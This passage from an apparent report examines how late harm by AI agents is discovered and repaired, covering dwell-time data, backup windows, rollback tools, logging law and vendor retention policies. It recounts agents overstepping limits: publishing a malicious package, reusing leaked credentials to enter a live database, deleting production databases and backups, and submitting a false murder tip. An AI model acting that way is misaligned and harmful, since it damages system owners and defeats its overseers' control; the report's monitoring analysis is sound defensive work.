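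Ransom notes also distort the figures for external notice. Press accounts, including Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, repeat Mandiant's comparison, in which the delay before external notice rose from 11 days in 2024 to 25 in 2025. But *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) put the 2024 median at 26 days when an outside party gave notice and 5 days when the attacker did. The 11-day figure almost certainly combines the two. If the 25-day figure covers only outside parties, their warnings came about as late in 2025 as in 2024, and the apparent rise results from a change of definition.

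Still, ransomware cannot explain the whole decline. It accounted for 13% of Mandiant's cases in 2025, about the same share as in 2019, yet the overall median fell from 56 days to 14. In 2025, 59% of the cases without ransomware were discovered within 30 days, so their median must be under a month, compared with 45 days in 2020. Detection seems to have become faster, at least in the kinds of intrusion that lead victims to hire Mandiant. Victims made 47% of the discoveries in 2015 and 52% in 2025, and their share ranged from 37% to 62% in the years between, so a rise in that share does not explain the improvement.

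A short dwell time also doesn't mean that anyone prevented harm. When a gang announces itself on the fifth day, the victim learns of the intrusion because its files are already locked. SecurityWeek objected to the 2021 figures on these grounds, arguing that dwell time has no consistent relation to the effect of a breach.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

In both security breaches and fraud, the slowest discoveries involve people whose activity looks legitimate. Much the same applies to agents, because an organisation gives an agent an account, permissions and a reason to be in the system, as it would a new employee. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) warns that the accounts agents use often carry high privileges and can be hard to inventory and monitor. The false murder tip and the visa applications went unnoticed for similar reasons. For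 harm of this kind, the 122 days for the North Korean workers or the 12 months for the median fraud is a more sensible warning than the 14 days for the median intrusion, but it is only a warning, since neither of the longer figures measures agents.

The advantage of internal detection also applies to agent incidents, but either the organisation running the agent or the owner of the affected system can make the internal discovery. An ordinary intruder will not help the victim, who has to rely on its own records or on a third party. With an agent, the organisation that ran it usually holds the best evidence and may be willing to share it. In Mandiant's terms, the Medicare breach was an external notice for the agency and an internal discovery for OpenAI. Better monitoring by the operator could therefore shorten delays that the owner of the affected system can do little about, provided that the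 operator then tells the owner.

Some of the ways human insiders get caught do not apply to agents. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's study, and more than half of the tips came from employees. About 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, such as living beyond their means or refusing to take holidays. An agent does not show these signs and has no colleagues to notice them. The nearest equivalent to a tip is a complaint from the owner of an affected website, who often does not know whose agent it was.

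However, an agent leaves a much better record than most people do. Of the frauds, 89% involved concealment, and in 39% the fraudster had created false paper documents. Spies and criminals delete logs and imitate ordinary administrative work. The agents in the known incidents mostly did not try to hide, but nobody had read their transcripts. That problem is easier to fix than an insider tampering with evidence.

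Security benchmarks for detection time look generous given how fast AI agents work. A company that finds an intruder in 9 days is doing well by Mandiant's standards, but in each of Anthropic's four break-ins, the agent had probably finished by the ninth day. Human attackers have sped up too. According to Help Net Security, the median time between one group breaking in and a second group taking over the access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Dwell time measured in whole days does not show such changes, and measuring delays in hours would be more useful for agents.

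A quick action may also be harder to discover later. An intruder who stays for four months or an employee who keeps stealing leaves new traces every day, giving the victim repeated chances to notice. An agent that enters a system for an hour and never returns leaves one set of traces, which becomes harder to find as newer records accumulate. Unless the damage is visible, the chance of discovery is unlikely to improve with time. Statistics on intruders who remain in a system could therefore be too optimistic for agents that leave.

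Agents also run in many copies, which share the same training and often the same instructions and tools. If one copy makes an error, others will probably make it in the same situation. A long delay lets the error recur across many runs, as it did in the visa case. But discovering it once gives investigators a specific pattern to look for in every other transcript. A fraud examiner who catches a single thief rarely has that advantage, because one employee's dishonesty is little evidence that another is dishonest.

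## How delay increases the loss and limits repair

The harm from discovering an agent's error late depends on how the loss grows before discovery. In the fraud cases, losses were larger when the fraud had lasted longer. But some agent errors do all their harm within seconds, and others cause almost no loss until a backup expires.

### Four patterns of loss

Some losses are complete at once. If an agent posts a company's unpublished results on a public page and a competitor reads them, the secret is lost that day. The company cannot reverse this, but it can respond better if it finds out early.

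Other losses grow at a steady rate. If an agent sets a price too low in an online shop, the shop loses roughly the same amount every day until somebody corrects the price, so doubling the delay roughly doubles the loss.

A loss compounds when errors produce more errors. If an agent records the wrong unit for a part in a supplier's database, staff and other agents may copy the entry into orders and forecasts, which other people then copy. A developer may also train a new model on the faulty records, and that model can repeat the mistake in unrelated documents.

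A loss can also become permanent after a deadline. If an agent deletes a folder, the owner can restore it from a good backup with an hour's work, but not after the storage system overwrites that backup. Similarly, a bank may be able to recall a mistaken payment at first, but there may be nothing left to recover once the recipient has moved the money.

The amounts in this table are invented, to show how differently the four patterns respond to delay.

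| Pattern | Assumption | Found after 1 day | After 7 days | After 54 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete at once | The leak costs $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Steady | $200 a day | $200 | $1,400 | $10,800 |
| Compounding | $1,000 at first, growing by 5% a day | $1,050 | about $1,400 | about $13,900 |
| Permanent after a deadline | $500 to restore within six days, $10,000 to rebuild later | $500 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

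Cutting the delay from 54 days to 7 prevents most of the loss in the steady and compounding cases. It saves nothing in the deadline case, where cutting the delay further, from 7 days to 5, would save $9,500. An organisation that doesn't know its deadlines can spend a lot on faster detection and still find every error after the deadline has passed.

Real incidents often combine these patterns. A stolen password is exposed immediately, and the thief can keep misusing it until someone cancels it. In the Medicare case, the agent was in the portal for about an hour, but the flaw it used stayed open for almost three more months.

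Some experimental evidence shows how agents' errors build up when nobody checks the work. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 language models real documents from 52 occupations and asked for an edit, then for its exact reverse, so a perfect model would have returned the original text. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. One of them, GPT 5.4, scored 94.3% after two edits and 71.5% after 20. The errors were few but severe, and the models gave no sign that anything was wrong.

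The damage within a single document slowed as the edits continued, although Laban and colleagues describe these errors as compounding. If every pair of edits had corrupted the same proportion as the first, GPT 5.4 would have finished at about 56%. The experiment shows that unseen errors accumulate, but not that they accelerate. Acceleration is more likely when other people and programs copy from the faulty document. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

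### Why many copies turn delay into volume

Suppose a fault leads to a harmful action in 1 of every 100,000 runs, and customers start a million runs a day. The fault then causes 10 harmful actions a day on average. There will be about 10 if the developer catches the fault within a day, and about 540 if the developer takes 54 days, the longest OpenAI could have taken to detect the Medicare entry.

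A clerk with the same error rate who handled 100 cases a day would make this mistake about once in 1,000 working days, so even a long delay in discovering it would usually involve only one error. All million runs share this weakness, whereas other clerks would have different ones. Testing before release may not reveal it, since a test of 10,000 runs would have about a 90% chance of showing no harmful action.

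High volume can also reveal a fault sooner. If one victim in a hundred complains and the developer acts on the first complaint, the fault will cause about 100 harmful actions before it is caught, whether those take ten days or a year. The number of victims then depends on how noticeable the harm is. But the developer must recognise a single complaint as the sign of a wider fault. If discovery depends on a monthly review, the harm grows in proportion to the number of runs. In a trial with 1,000 runs a day, the fault in this example would cause a harmful action about once every three months. At a million runs a day, it would cause around 300 between reviews.

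### The package that was public for an hour

Even a short exposure can cause serious harm. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published during a test was available for about an hour on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. According to Anthropic, the agent published three versions, and the package ran on 15 outside systems before the registry removed it.

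Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malicious code. One company's scanner leaked its access credentials during the installation, and the agent used them to enter that company's live database.

According to the AI Incident Database, Anthropic did not say when the incident occurred, so we don't know how long the company took to discover it. The registry had limited the spread by removing the package, but this could not cancel the stolen credentials, and the agent had already used them by the time Anthropic found the case in July.

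The agent's package reached few systems because it was new and no real software depended on it. Earlier in 2026, human attackers put code that stole credentials into LiteLLM, a package with 15 to 20 million installations a week. According to PyPI's *Incident Report: LiteLLM/Telnyx supply-chain attacks* (2026), the infected versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before the registry blocked them. That is about 780 downloads a minute, though one machine can account for many of them. The first user warning came after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and the registry took almost as long again to act on it. An agent that altered a popular package could plausibly do damage on the same scale before anyone had read the first report.

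PyPI advises programmers to set their software to ignore any release less than about three days old. Waiting gives other people time to find a malicious release before it reaches a cautious user, though it doesn't speed up detection. But it also delays urgent security repairs unless the user exempts them.

### How long actions stay reversible

The time available to undo an action can depend on how an agent carries it out. In spring 2026 an agent working for a customer of Railway, a cloud hosting company, deleted the customer's live database. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated. It found an access token on the user's computer and sent the deletion command directly to Railway's programming interface. A person who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a command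 sent through the interface took effect at once.

Railway recovered that customer's data, but in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's help forum, an employee told another customer that data deleted through the same interface on 13 April was permanently gone. It is unclear why the outcomes differed, but evidently customers could not count on recovery. By 1 May, Railway (2026) had extended the 48-hour window to deletions through that interface.

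Two days is enough when a deletion takes a website down, because someone will notice within minutes, but it is far too short for records that staff open once a quarter. For those, the owner depends on backups, which last longer but also expire. Railway's *Backups* lists three schedules that customers can combine. The last column of the table follows from the first two, since the most recent clean copy may already be days old when the error occurs.

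| Backup schedule | Each copy kept for | Last clean copy expires |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 6 days | 5–6 days after the error |
| Every 7 days | 27 days | 20–27 days after the error |
| Every 30 days | 89 days | 59–89 days after the error |

A customer who used all three schedules and discovered an error after 54 days would still have a clean copy from only one of them, and that copy could date from up to a month before the error. Restoring it without further work would erase 54 to 84 days of legitimate changes. If discovery took 97 days, the time between the Medicare entry and the public announcement, no clean copy would remain.

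Reversal windows also limit how much of the harm from a recurring fault people can undo. Suppose the fault causes 10 harmful actions a day, and people can reverse each one for six days. If the developer discovers the fault on day 54, people can still reverse about 60 of the 540 actions, but not the other 480.

A backup is less useful if the same command can delete it. On 26 February 2026, an agent running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, destroyed the live database of an online course platform run by the engineer Alexey Grigorev. His article *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026) explains that the agent had unpacked an old configuration file, which made it treat the live system as part of the clutter it was supposed to delete. The agent deleted the automatic backups along with two and a half years of coursework.

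Grigorev discovered the loss almost immediately because the platform was down. Amazon's cloud support staff found a backup that he could not see, but restoring it still took 24 hours. Early discovery let him ask for help while that copy existed, though he had no way of knowing how long it would last. He now keeps separate backups and automatically restores one every night to check that it works.

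### What late discovery takes away at each step of repair

Repair starts with stopping the agent. If the agent is still running, this prevents its next actions. The agent that published the malicious package continued until its session timed out, and by then it was preparing another. Stopping it when the registry removed the first package would have prevented that attempt. After a run has ended, people can only stop other copies of the agent that might do the same thing.

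The next step is to cancel every password and key that the agent held or found. This can take a lot of work. OSV's advisory *MAL-2026-6415*, on a different malicious package, recommends using another computer to replace every key stored on the affected one, and warns that removing the package may leave other malicious software behind. The longer someone has had a stolen key, the more chances they have had to create new accounts with it, so cancelling the original key may no longer shut them out. Keys that expire within hours reduce this risk even if nobody discovers the theft.

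After discovering harm, staff need to find everything the agent changed. If they discover it the same day, a list of recently changed files may be enough. Two months later, people and other programs have changed many of the same files, and some of the logs may have expired. If investigators can't tell which records the agent altered, they have to check all of them, or restore earlier versions of all of them and lose the good changes too.

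Restoring data becomes riskier as legitimate work accumulates after the error. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this on small text files. An agent edited a file, someone else then edited it, and the researchers tried to remove the agent's change. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the other person's work every time. Comparing the versions and removing only the agent's edit worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, this method left the decision to a person.

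Similar problems occurred in tests of other software. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, the usual command for undoing the latest change works if the agent's change is the latest. After a colleague had added another change, the same command removed the colleague's work from the current version and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so someone making a simple check would have concluded that the repair had succeeded. These tests were small and controlled, but a longer delay before a repair gives other people more time to make the changes that cause these failures.

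One of the Anthropic incidents probably left a victim needing this kind of repair. The agent that attacked a real company because the company shared a name with the fictional target also deleted some of its records. The earliest incidents in that group date from April. If this was one of them and the company kept backups on Railway's schedule, it almost certainly had no clean copy left when Anthropic wrote to it on 27 July.

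Correcting the original record does not correct the copies. A wrong figure may have gone into a customer's spreadsheet, a partner's database or a printed report, and the organisation that made the error may have no right to change them. Some people will also have acted on the figure. A shop can correct a stock count in seconds, but it can't cancel an order its supplier has already delivered.

Those affected need to know early because they can take steps that nobody else can. For example, only the security company whose scanner leaked credentials could replace those credentials and check its own database for other intruders. Notifying those affected also takes longer when the investigation starts late, because contacts change and the sender has to explain an event the recipient never noticed.

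### Tools that undo agents' actions

Researchers have built several systems to reverse an agent's actions, but most are designed for errors found while the agent is still working. *POLAR* (2026) summarises two of them. SagaLLM prepares an action to undo each step of a task, such as cancelling a booking, and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of the agent's actions so that a second agent can reverse them if the system's condition gets worse. Neither would respond if the agent entered a wrong price without any technical fault, because the task would appear to have succeeded.

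Restoring an agent to an earlier state is much easier than undoing its effects on the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that software can always restore an agent to an earlier point by removing the later part of its context, the text it is working from. Whether changes to the outside world can be reversed depends on the action. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both the context and the working environment to an earlier checkpoint, then lets the agent continue with a memory of what went wrong. This is useful inside a contained workspace, but it cannot undo an email already sent outside it.

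Little research addresses the harder task of reversing an agent's outside effects, such as a payment or a deletion. In *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, only 27 of 435 works include any way to roll back, and fewer still include a way to reverse outside effects.

*Cordon* (2026) holds back irreversible actions until it can check the whole task. A payment, for example, would wait until the software had examined the steps that led to it. This makes some otherwise irreversible actions reversible until the task ends. An error that passes the final check still takes effect. The evaluation covered 45 risky workflows but only five rollback sequences.

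Waghmare and Sufi also tried to estimate how many agent tools make changes that can be undone. They classified 536 tools, of which 203 change something. They rated 115 of those 203 (57%) as irreversible, either because the tool destroys data or because it sends information to outsiders, and only 31 as fully restorable. The ratings are drafts written with AI help. One of the researchers reviewed a sample of 148, again with AI assistance, and left only 75 unchanged, moving 67 towards less reversible and 6 towards more reversible. The 57% figure is therefore rough, but this review gives no reason to think it is too high. It is also a share of the available tools, not of the actions agents take, which may be mostly harmless edits.

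Agents might also repair the harm themselves. For *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) built 50 simulated tasks in which an agent had already done harm, such as posting a file of employee data in the wrong chat channel. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, often produced slow or unsafe repairs. When a second model, trained on human preferences, chose the best of ten plans, people preferred the resulting repairs to the unaided ones an estimated 67% of the time.

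The tasks began after the harm had been detected, so they do not measure how much harder a repair becomes after a delay. The preferences behind the second model may suit fresh mistakes better than old ones. The people who compared the plans often disagreed, but on the whole they favoured quick, narrowly targeted repairs over thorough ones. That preference makes sense for a message posted a minute ago, but if an error has been spreading through other records for two months, a quick repair of the original could leave most of the damage in place.

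## Keeping records of what agents do

When harm is discovered late, investigators depend on stored records to work out what the agent did, why it did it and whether other copies did the same.

### What a record has to contain

Suppose a company's purchasing agent cancels an order on a supplier's website, and someone notices two months later. The supplier's log records the cancellation but not the reason. An employee may have asked for it, the agent may have misread an email, or someone may have hidden an instruction in a web page that the agent read. The company would respond differently in each case, and it needs most of the items below to tell which happened. The last column assumes that one company developed the model, another put the agent to work, and a third owns the affected site.

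| What to record | What it helps to establish | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, and other text the agent read | Whether anyone asked for the action | Deploying company; the developer, while it keeps prompts |
| Tool calls | What the agent tried to do | Whichever of the two runs the tools |
| Results | What the agent saw, and whether the action worked | The same, plus the affected site's own log |
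| Model version and settings | Which other runs may share the fault | Developer and deploying company |
| Permissions and credentials | Whether the agent was allowed to act | Deploying company; the affected site, for accounts it issued |
| Person or firm the agent acted for | Whom to ask, and who may be responsible | Deploying company |
| Chain of thought | What the agent appeared to be trying to do | Developer; the deploying company may get only a summary |

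Each entry also needs a time and a time zone, as the confusion over the Medicare dates shows.

The location of a record depends on the tool the agent uses. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, when an agent operates a computer through its screen, the screenshots stay on the customer's systems. When it runs code in Anthropic's containers (isolated workspaces on its servers), Anthropic can hold the data for up to 30 days. When it fetches a web page, the publisher may keep the request under its own policy. For customers who reach Claude through certain Amazon or Google services, the cloud provider handles the data instead of Anthropic.

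Investigators can fully reconstruct what an agent did only while every essential record still exists. If the developer deletes prompts after 30 days and the website deletes its log after 90, an investigator on day 60 can see the agent's request but perhaps not what led to it. The deploying company is usually best placed to keep a complete copy, since it gives the instructions and often receives the results.

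Agents' activities are easier to record than people's. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that developers can design agents to automatically record their activities in detail, which nobody can do with a human employee. It adds that visibility remains limited, partly because agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. A complete transcript can also mislead, as it did when Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation.

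### Tracing an agent to the company that runs it

The owner of an affected site often has a log but does not know whose agent appears in it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by the AI governance researcher Alan Chan and colleagues, assesses three measures that could help: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier shows whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and, if so, which one. It would cover everything an agent does, including its use of outside services, whereas a watermark covers only the text or image it is hidden in. The activity logs are meant partly to help people trace delayed and diffuse effects. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) proposes that governments support identifiers that also show which developer is accountable.

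If every request from an agent carried its developer's name and a run number, and the website logged both, an administrator who found a strange request months later could send the number to the developer. The developer could then look up the run's transcript, if it still had a copy. The number would not have to reveal the user's identity to the website, because only the developer could connect it to the user.

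An identifier helps people reach the right company faster once they have noticed something odd. It would have helped the software maintainer whom AISI's agent pressured under false names, but it would have been less useful in the Medicare case, because nobody on the Australian side had noticed the request.

Identifiers are also easy to evade if the agent adds them itself. The operator's software can add them to outgoing traffic instead, but that fails when an agent finds another route to the internet, as OpenAI's agents did through the package store. The least controlled runs would then be the most likely to lack an identifier.

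Agent identifiers played no visible part in the incidents of 2026. The nearest equivalent was an OpenAI server name that Hugging Face found during its own investigation. Activity logging has advanced further. Anthropic, for example, now lets customers export records of their agents' activity to a monitoring service of their choice, though the feature is still in testing.

### How long a record has to last

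The longer an incident goes undetected, the more likely its record is to be gone by the time anyone looks. In a simple model of discovery delays, each undiscovered incident has the same chance of discovery every day, so the delays follow an exponential distribution. If the median delay is *m* days, the share of incidents still undiscovered after *t* days is 2 to the power of −*t*/*m*. Half remain undiscovered after *m* days and a quarter after 2*m* days.

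The table applies this to two medians from Mandiant's cases, 14 days for all intrusions and 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers. The last column gives the actual shares in Mandiant's 2025 cases, whose median was 14 days.

| Log deleted after | Still undiscovered, 14-day median | Still undiscovered, 122-day median | Mandiant's actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 23% | 84% | 38% |
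| 180 days | about 0.01% | 36% | nearly 12% |
| 365 days | almost none | 13% | 6% |

The exponential distribution is an assumption, and the last column shows that it can be badly wrong. With a 14-day median, it predicts that about one intrusion in 7,000 will go undiscovered for longer than a 180-day log is kept, but almost one in eight did. Real delays have a longer tail because any sample mixes obvious cases with well-hidden ones, and those still undiscovered after a few months are mostly well hidden.

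The median is therefore a poor guide to how long to keep logs. Under the model, covering 95% of incidents requires keeping logs for about 4.3 times the median, or 61 days when the median is 14 days. Even a full year of logs would not have covered 95% of Mandiant's actual cases.

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a suspected Chinese espionage campaign that used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM. The intruders went undetected for 393 days on average. In many cases this was longer than the victims kept their logs, so the evidence of how the intruders got in was gone. Mandiant calls 90 days the standard retention period for logs and advises organisations to keep them much longer. If the median time to discovery is 122 days, the simple model puts 60% of discoveries after day 90.

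The affected site's logs have to be kept long enough to cover the notification delay as well as the detection delay. If Services Australia had kept its server logs for exactly 90 days, the 19 June entry would have been deleted on 17 September, three days after staff began checking OpenAI's report.

The model also assumes that people discover the harm through a source other than the log. When the transcript is the only evidence, as it may have been in the Medicare case, deleting it can prevent discovery.

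### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes logging rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, but these rules do not apply yet. *Article 12*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, for which the log must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. It does not expressly require other systems to log tool calls, model versions or written reasoning.

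Two further articles set the retention period. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* covers providers, the companies that supply the systems, and the European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use them. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the median delay were 122 days, a company that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them before about a third of incidents surfaced.

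In 2026 the European Union amended the start dates for the logging duties, which now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also lets the AI Office, the EU's enforcement body, order companies under its supervision to retain data it needs to check compliance, though an order can't recover data that has already been deleted.

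These rules would probably have made little difference in the known incidents. Most of the agents involved were in testing or internal use, and a general coding or research agent does not count as high-risk merely because it can do damage.

European law also limits retention. Under the storage limitation principle in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as their purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed number of days, and the AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. An organisation that wants to keep transcripts for a year therefore needs a reason specific to those transcripts. Evidence that similar harm often takes months to discover is a better reason than a general wish to keep everything.

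### What AI companies keep

For business customers, retention ranges from zero to six years, depending on the product and the contract. The table lists the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026.

| Record | Kept for |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it |
| Stored state of agents using OpenAI's agent service | Until the customer deletes it |
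| Prompts and outputs of Anthropic's most capable models | 30 days |
| Transcripts of agents hosted by Anthropic | Until the customer deletes them |
| Transcripts from programs such as Claude Code on users' machines, in Anthropic's compliance system | 6 years by default |
| Sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems | Up to 2 years |

For its other models, Anthropic gives conflicting accounts of how long it keeps conversations. Its technical documentation says it does not keep their content by default, while *How long do you store my organization's data?* describes deletion within 30 days. A customer who may need the record later should keep its own copy.

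Many businesses have gone further and negotiated zero retention, under which the AI developer stores no prompts or responses once it has answered a request. This protects confidential material but prevents the developer from searching those runs later. If a fault turns up at one customer, the developer can't check whether it occurred at the others without asking each of them. If a customer becomes suspicious and turns retention on, Anthropic applies the change only to later requests.

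Providers usually keep some records even under zero-retention contracts. OpenAI warns that its agent service and some other features may still store data under these contracts. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that label content as potentially harmful.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on whether zero retention was compatible with their strongest models. From 9 June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required business customers to accept 30 days of data storage to use Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work, and each variation can look harmless alone. OpenAI announced in August that it expected to keep offering zero retention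 for its most advanced models by using a new technique (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

OpenAI did not dispute that some risks have to be monitored over a longer period. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop. The new system keeps the content in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. Automated checks look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of a problem. Anthropic announced a similar system on 1 September, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many customers,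 especially in regulated industries, had found the company's retention rule hard to accept.

So both companies ended up storing content for longer than a single request, with the customer holding it. This is considerably better than storing nothing, because evidence survives, but it moves responsibility for discovering harm to the customer. Anthropic's system sends alerts to the customer, which now needs staff to review them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A bank with a large security team can do that, but a smaller firm may store the evidence and leave the alerts unread. The automated checks also look mainly for serious misuse, such as hacking or stolen credentials, so they might well miss something like the false murder tip. The outcome would then depend on how long the customer chooses to keep the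 transcript.

### The case against keeping everything

An agent's transcript can be more intrusive than a chat log. A person chatting with a model chooses what to type, whereas an agent may open an entire mailbox to find one invoice, and the messages it opens go into the transcript. Many of the people whose messages it reads never agreed to use an AI system and do not know that a copy of their messages exists.

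Transcripts are also valuable to thieves because they can contain passwords, access keys and business plans from many sources in one place. If an agent breaks into a system, its transcript may hold stolen data. When Anthropic's agent reached a real company's database, for example, the transcript probably captured some of the data the agent read, so keeping it as evidence may mean keeping another copy of the victim's data.

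The cost of storage is a weaker objection to keeping records, at least for text. A million runs a day at one megabyte each would produce 180 terabytes in 180 days. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing it all would cost about $3,600 a month. Screenshots could multiply that many times over, but the expense would still be small for a company with a million runs a day. Securing the records, answering requests to delete personal data and paying people to review alerts are likely to cost far more.

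Lawsuits are a more serious concern. In May 2025, the court in OpenAI's copyright dispute with The New York Times and other publishers ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to erase. OpenAI called the order an "overreach", according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, the court reasoned that even short-lived data can become critical once a lawsuit begins, and that it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate.

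The two sides later agreed to end the duty, and the judge approved the agreement on 9 October. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to go on preserving logs from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had named. In March 2026 the same judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

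For about four months, a copyright dispute kept OpenAI from honoring its deletion promises to people who had no part in the dispute. A company cannot guarantee that safety records will be used only for safety, because a court may order it to keep them or hand them over. But deleting records also carries legal risks, because records can clear a company as well as incriminate it, and missing ones may count against it in court.

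### Keeping less, for longer

One compromise between storing whole transcripts for years and deleting them within a month is to delete the content early but keep metadata, such as the time, the model version, the account, the tools used and the addresses contacted. In ordinary security work, for example, Yoder and colleagues recommend that investigators use the simple record Windows servers keep of which accounts connected to them, because it often reaches much further back than the detailed event logs.

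Metadata is good for answering specific questions. If a government agency asks a developer whether its agents contacted a certain server in June, the developer can answer in minutes by checking a list of addresses. Metadata is much worse for finding harm that nobody suspects. In the Philadelphia run, it would show that an agent sent a form to a police website, but not that the tip was false. It is still personal data in many cases, because a list of the clinics and lawyers someone's agent contacted can reveal a lot about that person.

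Another compromise is to keep flagged runs for longer, as Anthropic does, but late discoveries tend to involve runs that no one flagged. Suppose a company keeps flagged runs for two years and everything else for 30 days, and its software flags half of all harmful runs. With a median discovery time of 122 days, 43% of incidents would still be discovered after the company had deleted the transcript. The true figure would probably be higher, because people are likely to take longer to find the runs that the software misses.

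Two additions would make up for some of this. A company can keep transcripts for longer whenever an agent changed something outside its own workspace, whether or not anything looked wrong. Software only has to recognise an action such as a payment or a submitted form, which is far easier than recognising harm. A company can also keep a small random sample of all runs. In the earlier example, where a fault caused 540 harmful actions in 54 days, a 1% sample would contain about five of them, enough to study the fault, with less than a 1% chance of containing none. It would very likely miss a single event such as the Medicare entry. Under one of its existing arrangements, OpenAI may retain a sample of requests for automated safety review.

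Restricting access to whole transcripts reduces the privacy risk of keeping them. By default, no one at Anthropic can read the conversations it keeps under its 30-day rule. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open them, for example after an automated flag, and Anthropic records each access in a log they cannot alter. For health data covered by US privacy law, the company offers an arrangement that relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs instead of immediate deletion, so even very sensitive material does not always require zero retention. These controls protect people from curious employees and, to some extent, from thieves. They offer less protection from a court's demand for the data, unless the customer alone holds the encryption key, in which case the court is likely to turn to the customer.

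Tamper-evident logs help investigators detect changes made to a record before they saw it. In a common design, each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry. Changing an old entry alters its code, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. If another organisation holds a copy of the latest code, nobody can rewrite the whole log undetected. This would be useful where customers store the transcripts, because a developer could keep only the codes and use them later to confirm that a customer's copy was intact. The codes cannot show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it or whether the software failed to record an action, so the logging has to run where the agent cannot interfere with it.

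Companies can also extract general findings and then discard the conversations. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations without identifying details and group similar ones together. Analysts see descriptions of the larger groups. A method like this could reveal that many agents were submitting forms after their practice websites failed to load, as in the visa case, and companies could keep the descriptions after deleting the transcripts. But the minimum group size that protects individual users also hides rare events, so although the method is good for noticing widespread faults early, it is a poor substitute for the transcript when investigating a single serious fault.

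## Reviewing agent records after the fact

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so a retrospective review narrows them in steps. The reviewers choose which records to search, and a filter that takes little compute discards most of those. A language model reads what remains and flags suspicious runs for people to check. If they confirm that an agent did harm, the company tells whoever was affected. The reviewers then improve the filter and search again.

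### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic went through these steps twice in the summer of 2026. The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, and in four of those runs Claude attacked the same company.

That is one harmful run in about 23,500, a very high rate for something so serious. The rate was high because Anthropic had chosen its records well, starting with tests in which agents were trying to break into systems. But to report quickly, the company had relied on AI agents to find the relevant records, and they missed the set of transcripts that contained the January break-in.

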